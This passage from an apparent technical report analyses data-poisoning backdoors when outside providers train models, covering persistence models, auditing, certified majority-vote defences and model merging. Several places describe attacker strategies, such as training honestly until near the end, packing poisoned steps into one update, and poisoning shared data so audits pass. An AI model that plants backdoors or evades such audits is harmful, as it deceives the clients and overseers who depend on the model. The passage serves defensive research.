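With four providers, two of them malicious, $\tau = 2$ and $\pi = 1$, the backdoor works after two steps only if both went to malicious providers, which has a probability of 25%. Three steps can go to malicious (M) and honest (H) providers in eight equally likely orders. If honest steps preserve the attacker's progress, the backdoor works after four of these: MMM, MMH, MHM and HMM. If honest steps reset it, the backdoor works after only three, because MHM fails.

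| Steps taken | Backdoor works, progress-preserving | Backdoor works, progress-resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 43.75% |
| Long run | 75% | 60% |

The long-run figures come from comparing two average times. Once the backdoor works, it keeps working for an average of

$$\mu_A = \frac{1 - q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

steps, which is 6 here. After absorption, restoring it takes an average of $1/p = 2$ steps if progress is safe and $1/p^\tau = 4$ if honest steps reset it. The backdoor therefore works for 6 steps out of 8, or 6 out of 10.

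In the progress-preserving case, the long-run share simplifies to $1 - q^{\pi+1}$, the chance that at least one of the last $\pi + 1$ steps was malicious. The share no longer depends on the injection budget, because the attacker uses that budget only once.

### When the backdoor persists

The researchers calculated the long-run shares for larger values:

| Malicious providers | $\tau$ | $\pi$ | Progress-preserving | Progress-resetting |
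|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 98.4% | 11.0% |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 46.9% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 68.6% | 0.02% |

With 90% malicious providers, the backdoor works essentially all the time in every case. The 99.9% and 99.2% in the second row are also the researchers' figures for 1,000 steps, by which time the chain has settled down. (Anyone checking the calculations should know that the paper's column for the time to restore the backdoor actually lists the time to build it from nothing. The percentages use the correct times.)

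An honest majority of providers therefore does not guarantee protection against a backdoor. Even with 90% honest providers, the backdoor could work about half the time or almost never, depending on how an honest training step affects a partly trained backdoor.

### Auditing one step in ten

To improve on absorption alone, the client audits a random share $v$ of the steps and catches a malicious one with probability $d$. It rejects the update and cuts the weight of the provider responsible, which makes that provider less likely to get future steps. With $v = 0.1$ and $d = 0.9$, the chance that a malicious step gets through falls from $p$ to

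$$p' = p(1 - vd) = 0.91p$$

Rejecting updates makes little difference. If half the providers are malicious, $p'$ is 0.455, and with $\tau = 5$ and $\pi = 10$ the progress-preserving backdoor still works 99.9% of the time. An attacker that needs two malicious steps has an 83% chance of getting both past the audit. Spot checks for fabricated training also often miss cheating when only a small share of the training is fake. In *SciCheck*'s tests, 31% to 49% of runs with a tenth of their segments faked passed ten random checks.

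The protection comes mostly from the penalties. The researchers prove that if malicious providers keep attacking, their combined weight tends to zero, and so does the chance that the backdoor works. But a malicious provider can keep its full weight by training honestly until it thinks training is about to end. The researchers rule this out by assuming that the attacker doesn't know when training will stop, though a falling learning rate might reveal this, as with RTTD.

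The model also has no false alarms, so honest providers never lose weight, but real audits do produce them. The intended audit, *PoTS*, sets its cut-off from the normal variation between honest runs. A stricter cut-off catches more attackers but also wrongly flags more honest providers.

### The test on CIFAR-10

The researchers simulated 100 providers training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Malicious providers put a 3×3 patch on images and poisoned 30% of each of their batches, so that the model would classify dogs with the patch as birds. Each result is an average over ten runs.

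In runs of 10,000 steps, the attack success rate was 99.8% when a single provider did all the training. With 100 providers, half of them malicious, it was 99.5%, so absorption alone barely lowered it. Auditing 10% of the steps and cutting a provider's weight by 20% each time it was caught lowered the rate to 7.2%. Clean accuracy was about 80% in all three cases, and the audits added 2.8% to the training time.

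That is a very good result for the price, but it's hard to reconcile with the settings. At the start, the client would expect about 45 catches in 1,000 steps, or less than one for each of the 50 malicious providers, and their share of the steps would only fall from 50% to about 46%. This agrees with the researchers' shorter runs, in which half the providers were malicious and the ASR stayed near its maximum after 1,000 steps despite the auditing. By a rough calculation, malicious providers would still get about a fifth of the steps after 10,000 steps, which is more than enough to keep the backdoor working, according to the chain.

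A drop to 7.2% would make more sense if the client had cut the weight of all the malicious providers each time it caught one. Their share would then fall below 1%. A real client couldn't do this, because it wouldn't know which providers were working together.

The audit was simulated with a fixed 90% detection rate. *PoTS* reports its results as distances between honest and dishonest updates, so the 90% seems to be an assumption. Its experiments used language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, not image classifiers. For one of these models, checking just the last layer didn't reveal the attack until half of the batch was poisoned, although checking a few more layers helped. *PoTS* also requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the provider, which could be hard to arrange with 100 providers.

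### From the chain to real training

The researchers estimated $\tau = 2$ and $\pi = 27$ for their CIFAR-10 attack, meaning that two malicious steps were enough to make the backdoor work and it then survived 27 honest ones. If 10% of providers are malicious and there is no auditing, the formulas put the backdoor above the threshold 64% to 95% of the time. With one malicious provider in 100, the range is 0.3% to 24.5%. A client that wants to rely on absorption therefore needs nearly all its providers to be honest.

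The researchers report that the measured ASR stayed between the curves for the two kinds of injection. This supports the model less than it appears to, because the curves give the probability that the ASR is above 50%, while the measurements are average ASRs. For example, a constant ASR of 49% would average 49% but have zero probability of being above 50%. The lower curve also isn't a true minimum, because it combines the attacker's worst case for injection with the attacker's best case for absorption, in which every malicious step fully restores the backdoor.

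The estimate of $\tau$ assumes that the attacker follows the rules. A provider with full control of the training could secretly run several poisoned steps in one turn and return the result as a single update. That could reduce $\tau$ to 1, and the long-run share would then be $1 - q^{\pi+1}$ regardless of how honest steps affect partial progress. The client audits only 10% of the steps, but an audit of that turn might well catch the attack. In one *PoTS* experiment, three hidden steps more than tripled the distance between the provider's update and the auditor's.

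The absorption lifespan is even less certain, because other backdoors last much longer than 27 steps:

- *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested a backdoor in a model that controls a robot. Clean fine-tuning lowered its success rate from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. Performance on ordinary tasks fell too, so some of the drop may not have been forgetting of the backdoor in particular.
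- Hu and colleagues measured their agent backdoor after each stage of clean training that followed pretraining. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, their largest model had an ASR of 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last, again counting any success in 32 attempts.
- *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a case where clean data helped the attacker. Training a backdoored model on other tasks reduced the ASR to 67%, but including clean examples of the original task brought it back to 100%.

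A single number may not describe absorption. Souly and colleagues taught a language model to switch to German in response to a trigger, then continued training on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. In the Markov chain, however, two working backdoors with the same number of honest steps behind them are in the same state, so they should behave identically from then on.

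The attacker also has some control over how long a backdoor lasts. In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) found that backdoors in federated learning lasted longer when clean images were mixed into the poisoned batches. Their attack, which changes how the network represents the poisoned images, produced backdoors that lasted 1.2 to 4 times as long as those from earlier attacks.

### When each provider has different data

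Sequential federated learning is the closest arrangement in federated learning to community training, but each participant trains the model on its own data, rather than a common dataset, before passing it on. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *SFedKD* that the model quickly forgets what it learned from one participant while training at the next, and that it forgets more when their data differ more. Later training could therefore erase what the model learned from an honest provider's private records, as well as the effects of poisoning. Xu and colleagues reduce forgetting by using models from the previous round to guide training in the next, but this might also preserve a backdoor if one of those models had one.

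How long a backdoor lasts also depends on which records the honest providers hold. In one experiment, Dai and Li made a model classify cars in front of a striped wall as birds. The backdoor lasted longer when the honest participants had no ordinary car images, because such images contradict the poisoned label. It faded faster when they had no bird images. Removing other classes made little difference. So if a backdoor makes a model classify dogs as birds, a provider with no dog images might count as honest in the chain but do little to weaken the backdoor. Giving every provider some shared examples of every class would help, as long as those examples are clean.

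### When honest providers hold the same poison

The Markov chain assumes that every honest step works against the backdoor. If someone poisons the shared dataset before training starts, honest steps can reinforce the backdoor. The researchers didn't test this, so the rest of this section is inference.

In the earlier example of 180 poisoned records among 50,000, if each step uses a batch of 128 images, about 37% of honest batches would contain at least one poisoned image. Over 10,000 steps, the model would see each poisoned image about 26 times. Since 75 poisoned images were enough in the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, the model would probably learn the backdoor even with no malicious providers, although the chain would give a risk of zero because $f = 0$.

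With partly overlapping datasets, the share of steps that use poisoned data matters more than the share of malicious providers. Suppose there are 100 honest providers and a step at any provider with the poisoned records counts as a malicious step, with $\tau = 2$ and $\pi = 27$ as before:

| Honest providers with the poisoned records | Backdoor works, progress-resetting | Backdoor works, progress-preserving |
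|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| 20 of 100 | 99.0% | 99.8% |

These figures exaggerate the danger, because the malicious providers in the experiment poisoned 30% of each batch, and an honest provider's batches would usually contain far less poison. Measuring $\tau$ and $\pi$ again at lower poisoning rates would show how much they exaggerate it. Even at lower rates, though, there should be fewer uninterrupted clean steps for absorption as more providers share the poisoned records.

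Auditing wouldn't help either. *PoTS* repeats a training step on the batch that the provider says it used. If that batch contains poison from the shared dataset, the poison will affect the auditor's update too, and it will match the provider's. So the honest provider passes the audit, keeps its weight, and continues to reinforce the backdoor.

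## Training on overlapping subsets and taking a majority vote

Poison in a shared dataset gets past the checks described so far because every provider trains on it. A client that decides who trains on what can prevent this by giving each record to only a few of the models. It then runs every input through all the models and takes a majority vote, as Gao and colleagues proposed in 2020. They relied on different providers having different triggers. A client that controls the subsets can instead prove that up to a certain number of poisoned records cannot change the answer, whatever they contain.

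### One record, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into $k$ subsets with no records in common. Their method, DPA, has three steps:

1. A hash function turns each record into a number, which determines the record's subset. The number depends only on the record itself, so an attacker who adds a record can't move any of the others.
2. The client trains one model on each subset.
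3. Each model votes on the class of an input, and the class with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the class that comes first in the list of classes wins.

Adding or removing one record changes one subset, so it changes at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class $c$ to a rival class $c'$, which cuts the winner's lead by 2. If the two classes have $n_c$ and $n_{c'}$ votes, the rival can't win as long as the number of added or removed records is no more than

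$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - n_{c'} - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. The client calculates $\rho$ for every rival and uses the smallest value.

Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, with 30 votes for "cat", 18 for "dog" and 2 for "deer". The answer survives any 6 changes, because moving 6 votes from "cat" to "dog" makes the count 24 to 24, and "cat" wins the tie by coming first in the list. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the new version may have a different hash and land in a different subset. If the client instead assigned records by a number that the attacker couldn't change, an alteration would count as only one.

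Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate. It applies to one input at a time, and the client can calculate it from models that may already be poisoned. If the vote tolerates 6 changes and the attacker made no more than 6, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. The certificate also covers backdoors, because the client counts the votes on the input it received, including any trigger.

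The proof requires that the same records always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix the random seeds. Outside providers usually can't promise this, so a client that hires them gets a slightly weaker guarantee. Rounding differences could also occasionally change a vote.

| Dataset | Subsets | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated on half of the test images |
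|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Using more subsets raises the certificate's upper limit of $k/2$ but leaves each model with less data. Handwritten digits are easy enough that 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each still vote correctly 93% of the time, even though half of them are wrong on a typical digit. On CIFAR-10, accuracy drops quickly as the number of subsets grows. Nine changes are only 0.018% of CIFAR-10's training images. The patch attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* needed 75 poisoned images against an ordinary model, so the certificate doesn't cover an attack of that size, although the vote might still defeat it.

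Levine and Feizi get much better results if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the images, without labels, and use only the labels in its own subset. With 1,000 subsets of CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and for half of the test images it tolerated 392 changed training labels. This would suit a client that already has its images and hires an outside company only to label them. The method doesn't cover an attacker who can add patches to the images.

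### Using each record in several models

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) adds overlap to DPA. In Finite Aggregation, the client divides the data into $kd$ small parts and trains $kd$ models. Each part goes to $d$ models and each model gets $d$ parts, so a model still trains on $1/k$ of the data on average. With $d = 1$, Finite Aggregation is the same as DPA.

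The subsets overlap only a little. Each of a model's parts also goes to $d - 1$ of the other $kd - 1$ models, so two models share, on average, a fraction $(d-1)/(kd-1)$ of their parts. For $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, that is about 2%.

It may seem that this would help the attacker, because one poisoned record now reaches $d$ models. But there are also $d$ times as many models, so the record still reaches the same share of them. The certificate improves because the client can work out the damage more precisely. Suppose the attacker adds a record to part $j$, and all $d$ models that use this part switch to the rival class $c'$. Each model that was voting for the winner $c$ costs the winner 2 votes of its lead. Each model that was voting for some third class costs it 1, and each model that was already voting for $c'$ costs it nothing. If $a_j$ of the $d$ models were voting for $c$ and $b_j$ for $c'$,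 the lead shrinks by at most

$$2a_j + (d - a_j - b_j) = d + a_j - b_j$$

For example, if a part goes to four models that vote "cat", "cat", "dog" and "deer", a poisoned record in it can cut the lead of "cat" over "dog" by at most 5. The DPA proof would assume a loss of 2 for every model, or 8 in total.

The client assumes that the attacker picks the most damaging parts. With $N_c$ and $N_{c'}$ now counting the votes of all $kd$ models, the answer survives $\rho$ changes if, for every rival class,

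$$\sum_{\text{the } \rho \text{ worst parts } j} (d + a_j - b_j) \;\le\; N_c - N_{c'} - t$$

On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$, setting $d = 32$ raised the share of test images that were classified correctly and certified against 10 changes from 46.4% to 50.3%. Ordinary accuracy stayed at about 70%. But the client has to train 1,600 models instead of 50, on subsets of the same size. The more careful calculation improved the certificate for 38% of the test images, by an average of 1.2 records. Few clients would pay for 32 times as much training to get gains this small.

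### From records to contributors

A certificate against 9 poisoned records isn't much use against a malicious provider that can poison thousands. The same argument also works for whole contributors, the parties that supply data, whether or not they train models. If all of a contributor's records go to one model, that contributor can change only one vote, however much poison it adds. To tolerate $f$ malicious contributors this way, the client needs at least $2f + 1$ separate groups, so each model gets at most about $1/(2f+1)$ of the data, which is a third for one attacker and a fifth for two.

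Qiao, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning*, look for ways to give each model more data. They represent the arrangement as a table with a row for each model, a column for each contributor, and a 1 wherever a model uses a contributor's data. Each column has a single 1 if the groups are disjoint and several if they overlap.

Ten contributors can form 210 different groups of four. If one contributor is malicious and a separate model is trained on each group's data, the attacker belongs to 84 of the groups, so the other 126 models are trained without its records. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) uses the same construction, with each group training its model by federated learning.

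If all 84 affected models vote for the same wrong class, at least 85 of the 126 clean models must be right for the correct class to win. Exactly 85 are enough only if none of the other 41 chooses the attacker's class. If every clean model that is wrong chooses that class, the client needs 106 correct models, because 105 would produce a tie.

| | Three disjoint groups | All 210 groups of four |
|---|---|---|
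| Share of the data each model uses | about 33% | 40% |
| Models without the attacker's records | 2 of 3 | 126 of 210 |
| Clean models that must be right | 2 of 2 | 85 to 106 of 126 |
| Total training, compared with one model on all the data | 1 time | 84 times |

Each model gets a little more data, and the vote can still be correct if some clean models make mistakes, which the disjoint version can't guarantee. However, this takes 84 times as much training. *FLCert* (2022) also takes a majority vote among models trained on different subsets of the contributors, and its guarantee likewise holds only up to a limited number of malicious ones. The limit in the example is one, because with two attackers only 70 of the 210 models would be clean, and the vote could fail.

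When there are many contributors and $f$ of them are attackers, about $(1-s)^f$ of the models are clean if each model uses a share $s$ of the contributors. More than half of the models must be clean. If clean models make no mistakes, each model can therefore use almost 50% of the data against one attacker, 29% against two and 21% against three, compared with 33%, 20% and 14% for disjoint groups. Qiao and colleagues describe $1/(2f+1)$ as the limit for majority voting in general, but the example shows that it applies only to disjoint groups.

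### When most of the models are wrong

Qiao and colleagues go further by looking at which models agree, as well as how many. For example, twelve contributors might be divided into four groups, A, B, C and D, with one model trained on each of the six pairs of groups. Each model then uses half the data. If the only attacker is in group A, models AB, AC and AD give the attacker's answer to a triggered image, while BC, BD and CD give the right one, so the vote is tied at three to three.

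The client can still tell which side is right. The three models on one side all used group A, so a single attacker could have caused their answer. The three models on the other side have no group in common, so it would take at least two attackers to corrupt them all, and two attackers would have corrupted five models altogether.

This reasoning holds only if every model that trains on the attacker's records learns the backdoor and the trigger always leads to the same class. Clean models also make ordinary mistakes, so Qiao and colleagues use a decoder that estimates which explanation is most probable, based on how often each model confuses each pair of classes.

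The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with twelve contributors, one to three of them malicious, each of whom poisoned 5% of its own data. The six-model arrangement should in theory handle two attackers but reliably handled only one. With two attackers, five models may agree while the sixth differs, and the sixth could be either the only clean model or one making an ordinary mistake. A 15-model arrangement, with each model trained on a third of the data, worked against up to three attackers, even though three attackers can leave as few as 3 of the 15 models clean.

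Disjoint groups had the lowest accuracy on clean data, particularly when the contributors held very different classes. The decoder also lowered clean accuracy slightly because it misclassified some ordinary errors as attacks. More seriously, an attacker could plant a weak backdoor that only some of the models learn. This would break the first assumption and could mislead the decoder, but a majority-vote certificate would still hold. If the client wants to use a fixed share of the data and tolerate a fixed share of attackers, the number of models also grows exponentially with the number of contributors.

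### Data owners who train their own models

In *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022), each data owner trains a model on its own records, so nobody has to hand over raw training data. The owners split their models and a small validation sample from each dataset into encrypted shares, which they send to several servers. The servers use secure multiparty computation, which lets them calculate a result together without any server seeing the inputs. They discard models that do badly on the combined validation data, then take a majority vote among the rest. An owner that lacks the hardware can have the servers train its model, though this takes more computation.

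Each owner has one vote, so the DPA argument applies to owners instead of records. If 20 owners' models all agree, any 9 of the owners could be malicious without changing the answer. This is true even if the attackers control training, because the proof holds for any model a malicious owner submits.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested a patch backdoor on a simple classifier that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7. When 20 owners pooled their data to train one model, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with just one poisoned owner. With SafeNet, it succeeded 0% of the time with up to 9 poisoned owners. Clean accuracy was about 99% with both methods. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures in ten classes, a larger network resisted the backdoor with up to 4 of 10 owners poisoned. But one poisoned owner could still change the predictions for 32% of the images that the attacker had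 picked because models classified them with low confidence.

On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, ten owners started from the same pretrained network and retrained only its last layer. The vote was 62.8% accurate, compared with 54.0% for one owner's model and 65% for a model trained on everyone's data. Only 51.9% of answers were both correct and certain to stay the same if one owner were malicious, and 39.8% if two were.

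For the Fashion-MNIST network, SafeNet trained 39 times faster than a system that trains a single model inside the secure computation. This figure excludes the time the owners spend training on their own machines. Each prediction takes 26 milliseconds, compared with 3.5 for the single model, because the servers have to run every model.

SafeNet also achieved higher certified accuracy than the method in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* in a test with 100 owners, where each method used 100 models. Overlap seems to have been a disadvantage here, but the other method's certificates may have been weaker because it used only 100 groups of two or four owners, when there are 4,950 possible pairs alone.

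### Records that reach too many models

All these certificates depend on knowing how many models a poisoned record can affect. In the earlier example, five providers all hold the same 10,000 records. Poisoning one of those records could in principle change all five votes, so the certificate is zero. More generally, a majority vote can't guarantee protection against a record that can affect half of the models or more.

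The client could fix this by using a hash to assign each shared record to only one provider. Each provider would then train on 10,000 records (2,000 shared and 8,000 private) instead of 18,000. If 180 of the shared records are poisoned, each provider gets about 36 of them instead of all 180. The certificate would still not cover this attack, because five models can tolerate at most two changes, but 36 records might be too few to plant a backdoor.

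Counting contributors has the same weakness. If ten hospitals download the same poisoned public collection, they amount to ten malicious contributors, even though all of them are honest. A client that expects this should group records by their original source rather than by who delivered them.

The certificate also assumes that every provider trains only on its assigned subset. A malicious provider that trains one model has one vote whatever it does, but the certificate can fail if other providers add records. For example, two of them might download the same public dataset to improve their results. A poisoned record in that dataset would then reach both models, making the client's count wrong. AFTUNE-style audits could reveal this, but comparing dataset hashes couldn't.

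When each provider trains several models, the client has to assign them carefully. Suppose the ten contributors in the earlier example also do the training, with 21 of the 210 models each. If the client assigns the models at random, the attacker will train about 13 of the 126 models that contain none of its data, and can corrupt those as well. The client can avoid this by giving each model to one of the four contributors whose data it uses. The attacker then controls no more than the original 84 models, although contributors have to show each other their records.

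### Larger datasets

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested DPA on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64×64 pixels. A single model was 52.5% accurate, a vote over 3 subsets was 35.9% accurate, and a vote over 16 subsets was 18.3% accurate. The largest possible certificate with 16 subsets is 8 records, so on this task the client would lose about two thirds of the single model's accuracy to protect against an attack on at most 8 of the 1.28 million records. The loss was smaller on the easier task of including the right class among the top 100 guesses, which the single model did 97.0% of the time and the 16-model vote did 83.2% of the time.

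Computing power was less of a problem. Wang and Feizi made each model narrower as the number of models increased, so training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model. Running all 16 was still several times slower than running the single model. A client could avoid this by averaging the models' parameters to merge them into one, but one bad model would then affect every answer, and the vote-counting proof would no longer apply.

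They also tested attacks far larger than the certificate covers. The attacker put a black square on randomly chosen training images and changed their labels:

| Size of the square | Poisoned images | ASR, single model | ASR, 16-model vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16×16 pixels | 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

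Splitting the data leaves each model's poisoning rate about the same but divides the number of poisoned images it sees by 16. If an attack's success depends on the number rather than the rate, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, the vote can protect against far more poisoning than its certificate guarantees. With 1,281 poisoned images, each of the 16 models sees about 80, which was plenty for the large-square trigger but too few for the single-pixel trigger. A client can't rely on this protection, because the attacker chooses the trigger.

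### Newer certificates

DPA assumes that one poisoned record is enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, then find the fewest changes across the models that would reverse the majority vote. In one CIFAR-10 test with 10 subsets, the vote on half of the correctly classified images could withstand 219 changed training labels, compared with 173 with 1,000 subsets.

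In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same type. Dividing the data may therefore not always be worthwhile. However, the certificate covers only changed labels, and the main results are for idealised, infinitely wide networks that use features from an existing model.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing a software tool into 500 subsets and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model on each. For half of the test cases, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. This guarantee applies whether or not the agent's original choice was right. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning. Running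 all 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 for a single model, although a client with enough hardware could run them in parallel.

The tool-calling models needed only 100 examples each because they started from a pretrained model. Levine and Feizi's label-only results also depended on a shared starting point. With 1,000 subsets of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0% when the models used shared features and 44.5% when they were trained from scratch. Starting from a common model makes voting far more practical, but if that model has a backdoor, the trigger may change every vote. The certificates cover only the data used to train the voting models from that starting point.

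Ghitu and Wicker also tested a run-off election, in which the models vote as usual, then vote again between the two leading answers. With 20 models based on OLMo-1B, 9 poisoned records couldn't change the first output token for 62.0% of prompts, up from 45.5% without the run-off. The run-off requires no extra training, so it is much more efficient than Finite Aggregation, which increases training 32-fold.

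In a separate test, they poisoned 10% of the data used to teach models which answers people prefer, to make the models bring up a chosen name or topic. No certificate could cover nearly that much poison, but a vote among 20 models cut the highest attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

Small datasets remain a problem. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to networks that learn from linked data, such as papers that cite each other. If an attacker can change both labels and links, the data usually supports only about 10 subsets. Dividing the data better raised clean accuracy by 15% to 20%, but hardly any answers were certified against even one poisoned label or link.

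## Averaging the models that several providers return

A majority vote requires the client to keep every provider's model and run them all on every input. The client can instead average the models' parameters and keep only the result, which is called model merging. The models must have the same architecture and, in practice, the providers must all have fine-tuned the same starting model. Otherwise the models' neurons may not correspond, and averaging the parameters position by position would produce a model that performs poorly. Merging takes little computation, but it has no certificate like the ones for voting.

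### What averaging does to a backdoor

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the starting model, and let $\Delta_i$ be the change that provider $i$'s training made to them. The average of $n$ models is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

Suppose that training on poisoned records adds a change $b$ to a provider's model. If only one of the $n$ providers has those records, the merged model contains $b/n$. If all $n$ providers have them and learn the backdoor in the same way, the merged model contains all of $b$.

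For example, suppose a parameter starts at 0.40, honest training raises it by 0.10, and the poison raises it by another 0.20. If one of five providers has the poison in its dataset, the average is 0.54, of which the poison accounts for 0.04. If all five have it, the average is 0.70, the same value that each provider returned.

Averaging does not shrink the starting model, so a backdoor already in it can survive any number of honest partners. Averaging also shrinks a provider's private knowledge by the same factor as a fault. If only one hospital has children's scans, whatever its model learned from them is reduced to $1/n$ of its original size.

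In reality, two models trained separately on the same poison won't change in exactly the same way. Let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity between their backdoor changes, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. If $s$ of the $n$ providers learn the backdoor, and their changes are equally large, the merged model keeps this share of each change along its own direction:

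$$\frac{1 + (s-1)\rho}{n}$$

### Why the attack doesn't shrink in proportion

A classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so a backdoor only has to raise the attacker's class above the others. Suppose an honest model scores the right class 2 points above the attacker's class, and the trigger adds 10 points to the attacker's class. If averaging divides the trigger's effect by the number of models, merging three models leaves 3.3 points and the attack still works, but merging ten leaves 1 point and the attack fails. The right class's lead varies across real inputs, so as more models are merged, the attack success rate (ASR) falls gradually at first and then quickly.

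The scores needn't shrink in proportion either. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, work through a simple network with two layers, $W_1$ and $W_2$, that just multiply the input. If the backdoor changes the layers by $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, its effect on the output is the input multiplied by

$$W_2\,\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2\,W_1 + \Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1$$

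Scaling the changes by $1/n$ divides the first two terms by $n$ but the last one by $n^2$, so the part of a backdoor that needs both layers to change together shrinks more. Li and colleagues found that the last term was small in their simulations and left it out of their analysis, but a deep network has many more combinations of layers.

For deep networks, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, calculate how far the features of an averaged model can be from the average of two models' features. The limit is

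$$\frac{\lambda\,\|\delta\|^2}{8}$$

where $\|\delta\|$ is the distance between the two models' parameters and $\lambda$ is a limit on how sharply the network's response curves between them. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible error. A merged model is therefore a predictable blend only if the providers' models stay fairly close together.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, subtracted a clean image classifier's parameters from a backdoored one's and treated the difference as the backdoor's direction. As they added more of this difference to the clean model, the attack success rate rose sharply while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

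### The first tests, on text classifiers

Arora, He and colleagues (2024) were the first to propose merging as a defence against backdoors, in *Here's a Free Lunch*. In most of their experiments, they fine-tuned BERT on four tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), spotting offensive posts (OLID), sorting news by topic (AG News) and deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). They used five attacks: BadNet inserts rare words; InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence; Syntactic rephrases the text with an unusual sentence structure; LWS swaps words for synonyms; and BITE introduces words that the poison has linked to the target class.

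For each task they averaged six models, one clean and five with a different backdoor each. The attacker had poisoned 20% of each backdoored model's training data. The table shows averages over the five attacks:

| Task | ASR before merging | ASR after merging | ASR of a clean model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
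| OLID | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| AG News | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| QNLI | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 89.5% | 88.9% |

Even a clean model, which has no backdoor, has an ASR above zero, because it makes ordinary mistakes and attacks that rewrite a text can confuse it. An ASR of 50.5% on OLID is only 8 percentage points higher than the clean model's.

Averaging weakened a backdoor even when the other models were backdoored too. On SST-2, averaging the BadNet model with one clean model cut its ASR from 100% to 59.3%, while averaging it with the four other backdoored models cut it to 17.3%. A model with a different backdoor dilutes the first backdoor about as well as a clean model does, and four models dilute it more than one.

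The poisoning rate made little difference to the ASR after merging. For LWS on SST-2, raising the rate from 1% to 20% increased the ASR from 81.2% to 97.9% before merging, but only from 26.8% to 32.0% after merging. Even 1% of SST-2 is more than 670 records, so these experiments don't cover an attacker who can poison only a few dozen.

All six models for a task were trained on the same dataset, apart from the poison that each attacker added to its own copy. This is the report's case of 100% overlap with poison local to each provider. Arora and colleagues also averaged the backdoored SST-2 models with clean models trained on other collections of reviews (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon). Adding one of these clean models left BadNet with an attack success rate (ASR) of 78.0% to 99.5%, compared with 59.3% when the added model was trained on SST-2. The IMDB model helped least, even though IMDB, like SST-2,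 consists of film reviews. Adding all three models lowered the ASR to 13.1% and reduced accuracy by about 1.4 points.

They also tried pairs of sentiment models from the public repository Hugging Face, whose training data they didn't know. The attack success rate fell substantially for these pairs too. None of these experiments used datasets that share only some of their records.

Training length also affects how much of the backdoor survives averaging. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through the data and the clean model for three, the averaged model still had an ASR of 67.3%, much higher than for other combinations. Longer training probably moves a model further from the starting point, which gives it more influence on the average. A provider that controls its own training can exploit this, so the client should at least compare how far each model has moved before averaging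 the models.

### Backdoors that survive merging

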